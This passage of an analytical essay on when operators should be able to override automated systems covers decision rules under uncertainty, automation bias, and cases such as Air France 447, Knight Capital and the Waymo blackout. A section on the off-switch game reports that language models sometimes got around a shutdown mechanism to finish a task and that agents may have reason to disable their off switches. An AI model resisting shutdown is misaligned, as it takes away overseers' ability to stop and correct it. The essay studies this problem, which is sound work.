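For the bank, the unknown state is the value of *q*. If it forbids overrides, its average loss per case is 10*q*. If it allows them, it still loses 10 units on each failure the operator misses, which is a fifth of them, and false alarms add to the loss, so the average is 2*q* + 0.02(1 − *q*).

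| | Loss if q = 0.0001 | Loss if q = 0.003 | Worst loss | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow overrides | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.019 |
| Forbid overrides | 0.001 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.004 |

Under maximin the bank allows overrides, because its worst loss is then 0.026 instead of 0.030. Under minimax regret it forbids them, because if it allows them and failures turn out to be rare, it loses 0.019 more per case than it had to, whereas if it forbids them it loses at most 0.004 more.

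The two rules use the same figures but serve different aims, so further calculation cannot settle the disagreement. A bank that a large loss could bankrupt has reason to care most about the worst loss, while one that can absorb either loss has more reason to avoid doing much worse than the best policy. In this example minimax regret seems more sensible, since following maximin means risking an extra loss of 0.019 to avoid one of 0.004. The conflict disappears when failures are more serious. If *G* is 100, both rules allow overrides over the same range.

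The statistician Abraham Wald considered maximin reasonable when nobody knows the prior probabilities, but Savage called it "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it could lead people to ignore any amount of relevant experiment. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) confirms that applying maximin typically means keeping the existing policy whatever the data show. If the old treatment has a known result and the new one might be worse, the old one always has the better worst case. A hospital that applied maximin in this way would never try a new sepsis alarm, and if it already relied on one, it might never try working without it.

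The statistician Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that removing an option nobody would choose can change which of the remaining options minimax regret selects. Manski replies that this does no harm in itself, because when only one option minimizes maximum regret, no other option does at least as well in every state.

An organisation can allow overrides in some cases and not in others. If the bank allowed them in a random 17 percent of cases, its largest regret would fall from 0.0041 to about 0.0034. It could also compare the two groups of cases and might eventually learn how well its operators perform.

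### When almost everything is unknown

The range in the bank's example came from past records, so it is a poor guide to a kind of failure that has never happened. Somebody has to choose the limits, and whether overrides are allowed may depend on that choice. If the bank thought *q* might be as high as 0.005 instead of 0.003, minimax regret would also allow overrides.

For an unprecedented event, no one can measure *h*, how often an operator recognises the failure, and *G*, how much an intervention would save, is also unknown. This can reverse the result under maximin. With *q* at 0.003 and *G* at 10, the bank benefits from overrides only if the operator catches at least two-thirds of failures. If the hit rate could be lower than that, the worst case is an operator who misses the failures and still raises false alarms, so maximin rules out overrides.

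A larger *G* can reverse that result again. If a failure might cause a loss of 1,000 units, an operator who caught only 1 percent of failures would be worth having at the same value of *q*. Anyone who can imagine a bad enough disaster can therefore justify an override. But the same argument works against overrides, since a wrong override may also cause a disaster. Shutting down a power grid because of a false warning could kill people, which would make *L* greater than 1. When both mistakes could be catastrophic and nobody can put limits on the harm from either, maximin and minimax regret give no useful guidance.

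An organisation cannot calculate this condition for unprecedented failures, because it cannot know how often they will occur. The condition is still useful because it also depends on the harm a wrong override would do, which the organisation can reduce.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

A wrong override does little harm if the operator can undo it, and a short interruption may also reveal whether the algorithm has failed. Suppose a warning appears at a trading firm, and *p* is the chance that its algorithm has failed. If the firm leaves a failed algorithm running, it loses 100 units. Selling everything prevents that loss but costs 6 units if the algorithm was sound. The firm can also pause trading for an hour, which costs 0.5 units and lets it find out whether the algorithm has failed. If it has, the firm loses another 5 units during the pause.

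| Action | p = 0 | p = 4% | p = 50% | p = 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it running | 0 | 4.0 | 50 | 100 |
| Sell everything | 6 | 5.8 | 3 | 0 |
| Pause for an hour | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3 | 5.5 |

Pausing has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of failure is between about 0.5 and 50 percent, so the firm does not need a precise estimate. Even if it has no idea what the chance is, pausing is the best choice under both maximin and minimax regret. Option value is the economic term for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives.

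The advantage depends on the firm learning something during the wait. If it knows no more after an hour, it has lost 0.5 units and faces the same decision. A large intervention can also prevent learning, as when jailing a defendant makes it impossible to see how they would have behaved if released.

Some overrides are much easier to undo than others. The hospital in Michigan could have switched its sepsis alerts back on at any time, while a fund that sold everything in August 2007 could not undo its losses.

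However, irreversibility can also be a reason to intervene early. If an algorithm is about to delete the only copy of a company's records, letting it run while someone investigates could destroy them permanently. An operator should stop it on fairly weak evidence, because the company can still delete the files later. Other systems, such as an aircraft in flight or a ventilator keeping a patient alive, can't be paused without harm.

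### Why a machine might accept an override

Unlike the algorithm discussed so far, an AI agent may be able to prevent an override, for instance by disabling its off switch. An agent with almost any goal has some reason to do this, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) examined when an agent would have reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what the person wants. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The person knows the action is worth *U* to them, and switching off is worth 0.

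Suppose the robot believes that there is a 60 percent chance that the action is worth +10 and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −10. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits, a perfectly rational person will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 6. The robot gains 4 by leaving the decision to the person. In general, its gain from waiting over its next best option is

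Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0)},

which is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. The person's decision gives it information about *U*, and free information cannot make a rational decision-maker worse off.

People make mistakes, though. If the person in the example chooses wrongly a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, which is better than acting immediately if *e* is below 40 percent. If the robot assigned a 95 percent probability to the action being good, waiting would be better only if the error rate were below 5 percent. At 100 percent, any error at all would be a reason not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, and reach a similar conclusion. They also argue that some machines should not defer. For example, a self-driving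 car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, proved a related result for a machine that learns a person's preferences from examples of their choices. If the person is imperfectly rational, the machine has reason to defer only if it is uncertain about those preferences. Uncertainty alone is not sufficient, because a machine that is only slightly unsure may still expect to do better than a person who often errs.

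In their later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a model that kept only a single best estimate of a person's preferences never deferred in 1,000 simulations, each using 30 noisy examples of those preferences. If consulting the person has any downside, a machine without uncertainty will not defer even to someone perfectly rational. The paper also warns against forcing people to choose between options they cannot compare, because they may choose differently each time, which makes them look less rational to the machine and gives it less reason to defer. Such choices seem likely to be common in large worlds, where an operator may have to weigh safety against cost with no agreed way of trading one for the other.

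These results are about uncertainty over what people want, but an algorithm in unfamiliar conditions may be wrong about the facts even when its goal is certain. The basic game also assumes that the robot's beliefs match the true probabilities, an assumption that distribution shift undermines. A machine that grew more confident as it became wrong, like some of Lee's models, would have less reason to accept correction when it needed correction more. Making every machine extremely unsure would not solve the problem because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, an underconfident agent is ineffective.

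Even a machine with accurate beliefs may have reason to bypass a rational person if each knows something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that has code for deleting some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

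| | Old code | New code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The assistant knows which code is old, and old code can do little harm, so it doesn't need to ask before running it.

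If the assistant could tell the person everything it had observed, it could safely leave every decision to the person. But Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, or allowing only limited communication, can make it best for the assistant to defer less. In their model this never harms the person, because the assistant has exactly the same interests. Real designers cannot be sure that the interests match, and may reasonably give up some expected benefit to keep a working off switch.

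There is also some evidence that AI systems resist being stopped. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. They propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task, so that no expected benefit from continuing could outweigh it. Under that design, the machine would stop even when it was sure the person was making a mistake.

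### A worst-case rule in software

Engineers could also build caution into the algorithm, so that it needs fewer overrides. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory that separates ordinary probabilities from Knightian uncertainty. When an agent has no good grounds for a probability, it keeps a set of possibilities and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds a simple agent of this kind and tests it on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machine arms with unknown payouts.

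In one test, an agent chose between two arms without knowing which paid out 70 percent of the time and which paid out 30 percent. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying arm also carried a small chance of a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the ordinary Bayesian agents started with a fixed probability. The table gives the results for Bayesian agents that always chose the arm with the higher expected value. Regret is the expected payoff an agent lost compared with the best possible strategy.

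| Actual share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assuming 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, assuming 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, assuming 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent that assumed the correct share, and far better than one whose assumption was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. An agent would lose that much by choosing the worse arm 99 times, so the infra-Bayesian agent apparently avoided the better arm almost throughout. Whether that is too cautious depends on how likely a serious mistake about the risk is, and nobody knows that likelihood under Knightian uncertainty.

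Savage's complaint also applies to another test. One arm paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and these probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4, and would have kept choosing it however often the first arm did better. Aryal and colleagues defend this because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its payout. That is sensible against an adversary, but a hospital that ignored a year of good results from a new treatment for the same reason would harm its patients. A Bayesian agent that treated all the permitted probabilities as equally likely would also have chosen the second arm, so this test does not show that the worst-case rule was needed.

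The agent was also limited to small problems with few possible outcomes, and its designers had included the trap among the worlds it considered. If they had not thought of the trap, the agent would have had no reason to avoid the higher-reward arm.

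## Whether a person can notice the failure and take control in time

At the higher failure rate in the earlier bank example, overrides were worthwhile only if operators caught at least two-thirds of the failures. To catch a failure, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, choose a response and carry it out before the harm becomes permanent. Suppose an operator has a 90 percent chance of completing each step after completing the ones before it. The chance of completing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, just short of the required two-thirds.

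### Noticing that something is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error it leads to. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a pilot might stop scanning the instruments because no warning has sounded. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, as when a doctor orders an unnecessary invasive test. Earlier research suggests that people rely on machines too much when a task is complex or time is short, and an emergency usually involves both.

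In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that reliable systems are especially hard to supervise. People who watch one tend to become complacent, depend on it too much or lose confidence in their own judgment. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 2 percent of cases and an attentive supervisor catches 80 percent of them, so 0.4 percent of cases end in an uncorrected mistake. An upgrade then halves the error rate to 1 percent. If the supervisor relaxes and catches only 30 percent of the mistakes, 0.7 percent of cases end in an uncorrected mistake, more than before the upgrade.

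Zerilli and colleagues conclude that, except in special circumstances, organisations should not use algorithms for high-stakes decisions unless the algorithms are significantly better than people at the task. An algorithm that good does little harm even if its supervisor is not paying close attention. But an algorithm can meet this standard for years in a stable environment and then fail when conditions change, after its good record has made its supervisors inattentive.

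Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were more alert than this argument would lead us to expect. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scored the risk from 1 to 20, using records such as earlier welfare cases and contact with the courts. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would end up in care, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it. But a technical fault made the tool read some records as zero, so some of the scores were wrong.

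De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and compared them with decisions on 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low, but about 30 percent of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because social workers later offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the rest. Among calls that should have carried the mandatory label, workers investigated roughly the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

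Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They declined 34 percent of the investigations that the screen labelled mandatory, and 43 percent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. If we count every override of a correct label as a false alarm, their hit rate was 43 percent and their false-alarm rate was slightly under 34 percent, a small difference. But some of these overrides may have been good decisions, because the workers knew what the caller had said and the tool did not use that information.

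These workers also had two advantages that many operators lack. They could look up the original records, where the information the tool had misread was still correct, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The fault was clerical and the cases were otherwise ordinary, so although the study shows that people can notice a miscalculation, it does not show that they can recognise an unprecedented danger.

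### Understanding a failure without practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument about lost skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the operator the ones they found too difficult to automate. The operator must also take over when the plant behaves abnormally, which demands more skill than running it normally. But someone who rarely controls the plant by hand gets out of practice, and may not have followed events closely enough to know what state it is in. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

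Her paper did not measure how much skill people lose. Two recent studies of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, come closer. Many doctors now use AI that marks suspected polyps on the video screen. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured this rate in examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland carried out without AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, the rate fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4 percent in the three months after. The 95 percent confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points is 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study did not assign examinations at random, so differences in patients or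 season may have affected the result. The review found no other direct evidence on the question.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

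| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant. Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Between the first and last phases, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed about the same. Some of the inexperienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so a modest change could have gone undetected.

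Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up its AI for good, but much less so for an operator whose system fails in the middle of a shift, who, like the Polish doctors, was still using it. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

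### Choosing a response in two flights

Two aircraft accidents in 2009 show how much choosing a response depends on understanding the problem. Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June when ice crystals probably blocked its speed sensors. According to the final report of France's air accident investigation bureau (BEA, 2012), the speed readings became wrong and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds later, killing all 228 people on board.

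The two copilots noticed the problem quickly. One immediately said he had the controls, and 11 seconds later the other said they had lost the speeds. But they did not connect the lost readings with the procedure for unreliable speed readings. The copilot who was flying raised the nose, so the aircraft climbed and slowed until it stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he kept raising it.

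The captain, who had been resting, came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Around that time the speed readings became invalid and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. When the copilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning restarted. A crew that did not understand the warning could easily have taken its return as a sign that lowering the nose was a mistake.

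It was not always clear who was flying. The second copilot once took over the controls without announcing it, and the first took them back almost at once, also without a word. The BEA concluded that the crew never recognised the stall. Bainbridge's argument fits the case well, because one of the copilots had flown 204 hours in the previous six months but had made only 11 take-offs and 9 landings, and the BEA found that neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude.

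On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of geese about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, said "my aircraft" to take the controls from the first officer, and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the collision. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries.

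The NTSB accident report *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) credits the captain with starting an auxiliary generator before the checklist called for it. The generator kept the flight computers fully powered, which preserved the automatic protection that stops a pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. The captain chose where to land, and the protection let him fly slowly with less risk of losing control.

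The protection also limited the captain's attempt to raise the nose just before touchdown, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's account, *Airbus SAS A320-214*. The captain and the automatic system worked together, but the captain did not have full control in the last few seconds. The NTSB recommended that airlines teach pilots how the protection can affect an aircraft's response.

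The two crews had a similar amount of time but very different information. Sullenberger knew what had happened, his instruments were working and he still had the automatic protection. The Air France crew had unreliable speed readings and lost part of that protection when the autopilot disconnected. Flight 1549 is weaker evidence for human override than people often assume, because the automation was still working after the engines failed and Sullenberger never had to work out whether to believe his instruments.

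### Acting before it is too late

A good decision may still come too late. In simulator tests for the investigation of flight 1549, some pilots who turned back as soon as they lost thrust reached a runway. One pilot crashed after waiting 35 seconds to turn back, a delay meant to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognise the problem and decide what to do.

Researchers have often measured this delay in driving simulators, where an automated car asks the driver to take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), drivers who faced no emergency took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 110 kilometres an hour,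 a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds and nearly 800 metres in 25.7.

A driver who has taken the wheel does not necessarily have the car under control. *Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving. Most of these experiments also start timing when the car issues a takeover request. A car that fails to detect an unfamiliar situation issues no request, so its driver needs extra time to notice the problem.

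Harm can build up much faster in financial trading. On 1 August 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital lost control of its order system for about 45 minutes, which eventually cost it more than $460 million. According to the market regulator's penalty order, SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new software to only seven of the system's eight servers. The eighth still held old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders activated it. The old code no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

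Knight's staff had 45 minutes, about 100 times as long as the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment needed, so slow reflexes do not explain the loss. Before the market opened, an internal system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior employees noticed a large position building up in one account, but the account held trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

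Knight also had no procedures to guide staff through such an incident, including none for halting the system when it behaved abnormally. Its technology team removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. The system stayed connected to the market while the team searched for the cause. Stopping all orders would have required much less understanding of the problem than repairing it.

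### Many failures at once

An organisation may have enough operators to handle one failure at a time but too few for hundreds at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in the service. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation created a backlog.

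According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave its regulator, its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars standing at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help, although some were due to ordinary traffic or other drivers. The car eventually drove on by itself in more than 96 percent of these stops.

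Only 829 Waymo cars spent any time in the area, and a spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco that some had stopped more than once. Some accounts mistakenly reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo. According to SFCTA (2026), the city's transport authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

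The main limit on the remote staff seems to have been the number of requests. *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025) reports that a Waymo spokesperson at first also blamed local connectivity. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had knocked out mobile networks. But Waymo's later explanation to the regulator mentions only the volume of requests. KQED reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, or one for every 43. It is unclear how many were on duty that evening, and Waymo declined to give a city hearing the ratio of operators to cars in service.

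A low ratio of operators to cars can work well on a normal day. Suppose 20 operators oversee 800 cars, each of which needs help 1 percent of the time. On average, 8 cars need help at any moment. If their problems are independent, the chance that more than 20 need it at once is below 1 in 10,000. But suppose a power cut makes 200 cars request help at once, and each check takes 30 seconds. The operators can answer 40 requests a minute, so the last car waits about five minutes. Frank Knight's example of fire insurance depends on the same independence, since pooling works only if the buildings do not all burn together.

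Answering the requests one by one might not have cleared the streets either. Stanford CIS, a technology and law research centre, points out that some of the stalled cars were blocking others, so operators may have had to move them in a particular order. A remote worker who sees one car at a time cannot easily work out that order. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

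Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The second change makes the fleet less dependent on people in the kind of emergency for which Waymo introduced the human check. That is reasonable if the cars can cross dark intersections safely, as they mostly seem to have done, but it also means fewer human checks in conditions that are still unusual.

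### What makes the power usable

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person must meet four conditions to oversee a system effectively. They must have the power to change the system's behavior or its consequences, know enough about the situation to tell when and how to use that power, have control over their own actions, and intend to reduce risk. Control over one's actions includes being able to stay attentive, so a job too dull for a normal person to concentrate on does not meet the conditions, however good the system's controls are.

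An operator facing a failure without precedent needs some knowledge from outside the system. The hotline workers had the original records, while the Air France crew had no speed reading they could trust. The operator also needs recent practice doing the task without the machine, which may mean switching it off on some ordinary days. For example, a hospital could have its doctors perform some colonoscopies without AI and track how many polyps they find. If the AI helps, though, doctors working without it may miss polyps that it would have marked.

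Organisations can test their operators with drills that introduce faults into a simulated system without warning. They can record how long each step takes and how often operators intervene when nothing is wrong. This gives estimates of the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, which real failures are too rare to provide. Some drills should involve many faults at once. After the power cut, Koopman told Axios that Waymo should hold mock disasters at its testing sites and invite city officials. However, drills can include only failures that someone has thought of, so good results are closer to an upper limit on how well operators will handle a new kind of failure.

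If a drill shows that operators need five minutes to respond and the system can do permanent damage in one, more training is unlikely to make them fast enough. The organisation then has to slow the system down or let an automatic limit act first. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. In 45 minutes, those trades left the firm with positions worth about $6.65 billion, an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second, too fast for anyone watching the screen to react.

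## Unlimited override, limited override and stop switches

An organisation can give its operators an unlimited override, a limited override, or only a stop switch, which lets them halt the system but not direct it. Limiting people's power over an automated system usually involves a trade-off, because a limit that prevents mistakes can also prevent someone from fixing a problem. At Knight Capital, a working $2 million limit would have contained the damage, but it would also have blocked an employee who had a good reason to trade more.

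### Arguments for unlimited power

The case for unlimited override is clearest for a new system that nobody fully understands. Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* uses NASA's Mercury flights of the early 1960s to argue that such systems are bound to fail in unexpected ways, so an operator should be able to intervene "without constraint". Engineers had largely automated the Mercury capsule, but the astronauts were test pilots and asked for manual controls. During John Glenn's flight in 1962, the automatic system that kept the capsule pointing the right way malfunctioned and began using up the fuel he needed for re-entry. Glenn switched to manual control to save fuel, reset the automatic system in time for re-entry and corrected its small errors by hand. When the automatic system failed on the last Mercury flight, Gordon Cooper lined up the capsule, fired its retrorockets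 himself and landed on target.

But NASA limited what the astronauts could override. They could steer the capsule, but NASA refused their request to control the rocket that carried it into space. The manual controls also caused problems. Scott Carpenter started his re-entry late and left the manual and automatic systems on together for 10 minutes, so he ran out of fuel and came down 250 miles from his target. NASA could limit the astronauts' control to the capsule without foreseeing which part would fail. Designers can rarely list every event that might call for an override, but they can usually list the actions an operator could take, so they can limit those actions without predicting the events.

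Somebody still has to decide what to do in situations the rules don't cover. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart study this problem in contracts between firms, distinguishing specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything else. Listing every right over an asset is costly, so it may be best for one party to buy all the residual rights, which is how they define ownership. For example, a hospital's contract for a diagnostic system may cover maintenance and data but not what to do when a new virus appears. Whoever holds the residual rights then decides whether to keep the system running.

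The same theory explains why one party should not always hold all the residual rights. When one side gains these rights the other loses them, and may then have less reason to invest in the arrangement. Suppose that giving the hospital the final say would lead it to train its staff to spot failures, saving $3 million, but would also lead the software company to spend less on improvements, at a cost of $1 million. The hospital should then have the final say. If the figures were reversed, the company should have it. Hart adds in *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017) that splitting these rights between several owners is sometimes more efficient. So someone must hold the remaining authority, but it need not be the operator on duty. At Michigan, for example, a committee decided to switch off the sepsis alerts.

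Critics of limits also point out that any limit is a forecast. A firm that forbids its traders to sell more than $50 million of shares in a day has in effect predicted that selling more will never be right. That prediction is most likely to fail in the kind of crisis for which the firm wants human judgment. But a firm that sets no limit is also in effect predicting that no trader will ever make a ruinous mistake. One answer to the critics is to base the limit on what the firm can afford to lose, which requires no probabilities. A firm with $200 million of capital might let each trader put at most $50 million at risk because it could survive losing all of it, whatever the cause. Such a limit works less well when the danger is doing too little. If the algorithm has built up $500 million of bad investments, a trader who can sell only a tenth of them cannot save the firm, and someone with more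 authority has to step in.

Finally, people cannot fairly be held responsible for what they cannot control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. Frank Knight thought that bearing uncertainty and exercising responsible control "are inseparable". On this view, an airline that holds its pilots responsible for a crash must give them full control of the aircraft.

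An employer can meet this objection by accepting responsibility for whatever lies outside the limits it sets. Frank Knight's principle that control belongs with those who bear the losses also gives operators less support than it seems to. Knight argued that when salaried managers run a company and shareholders bear its losses, the shareholders still have control because they choose the managers. Most operators are in the managers' position. A pilot shares the passengers' danger, but a trader who makes a ruinous mistake usually loses only a job. By Knight's principle, the firm's owners are therefore entitled to limit what its traders can do.

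### Arguments against it

Operators mostly use the power to override on ordinary days, although organisations grant it with emergencies in mind. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) mentions a consumer electronics company whose experts were overriding a new inventory tool more than 80 percent of the time after a year. The paper itself studies the Spanish fashion retailer Zara, which in 2010 introduced a tool that recommended clearance-sale prices. A prototype had raised revenue by almost 6 percent in a pilot test. Managers were free to set other prices, and those at Zara's franchises at first followed the tool only 46 percent of the time.

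The overrides had little to do with emergencies. The tool aimed to maximise revenue, but managers could see unsold stock more easily than lost revenue. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that the stock would take to sell was associated with a 2.3 percent higher probability of an override and a 10.8 percent larger departure from the recommended price. Each extra price that a manager had to set was associated with a 6.8 percent higher probability of an override. Managers with more work apparently fell back on their old rules, even though accepting the recommendations might have saved them time. Franchise managers showed a weak tendency to do the opposite.

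Zara reduced the overrides while still letting managers override the tool. It first showed them the revenue measure that the tool was maximising, which had no significant effect by itself. It later added a reference point that made the measure easier to interpret. After both changes, franchise managers followed the tool's recommendations 9.5 percentage points more often, but they still overrode more than 40 percent of them.

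Some people rarely override automated systems. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* reports that in freestyle chess, where players may consult computers, the best players overruled their programs only a handful of times a game. Some grandmasters did badly because their confidence led them to interfere too often. An organisation cannot count on finding many operators who are both skilled and modest.

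Incentives can distort overrides even when the operator's judgment is good. Suppose a trader receives 10 percent of any profit and pays nothing towards losses. A bet with an equal chance of making $10 million or losing $12 million costs the firm $1 million on average but earns the trader $500,000. If the firm's risk system blocks the bet, the trader has a good reason to override it. Vivid events distort judgment too, as when the weaker bail judges released fewer people after an unrelated defendant's arrest. Restricting operators does not remove the incentive problem, because the people who set the limits have incentives of their own. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping a factory running, for example, may make its stop button hard to use.

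The most serious objection to an unlimited override is that it removes protection against human error. On 28 March 1979, a fault at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut off water to one reactor's steam generators. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel continued to produce heat. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, so cooling water escaped. An indicator light in the control room responded only to the signal telling the valve to close, and the operators believed that the valve had closed.

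About two minutes later, emergency pumps started automatically and forced roughly 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor system. The operators saw the water level rising in a tank connected to the reactor and concluded that the system held too much water. They had been trained not to let that tank fill completely, and within a few minutes they shut off one pump and throttled the flow from the other. About half of the reactor's core eventually melted. The commission President Carter appointed to investigate, led by John Kemeny, concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

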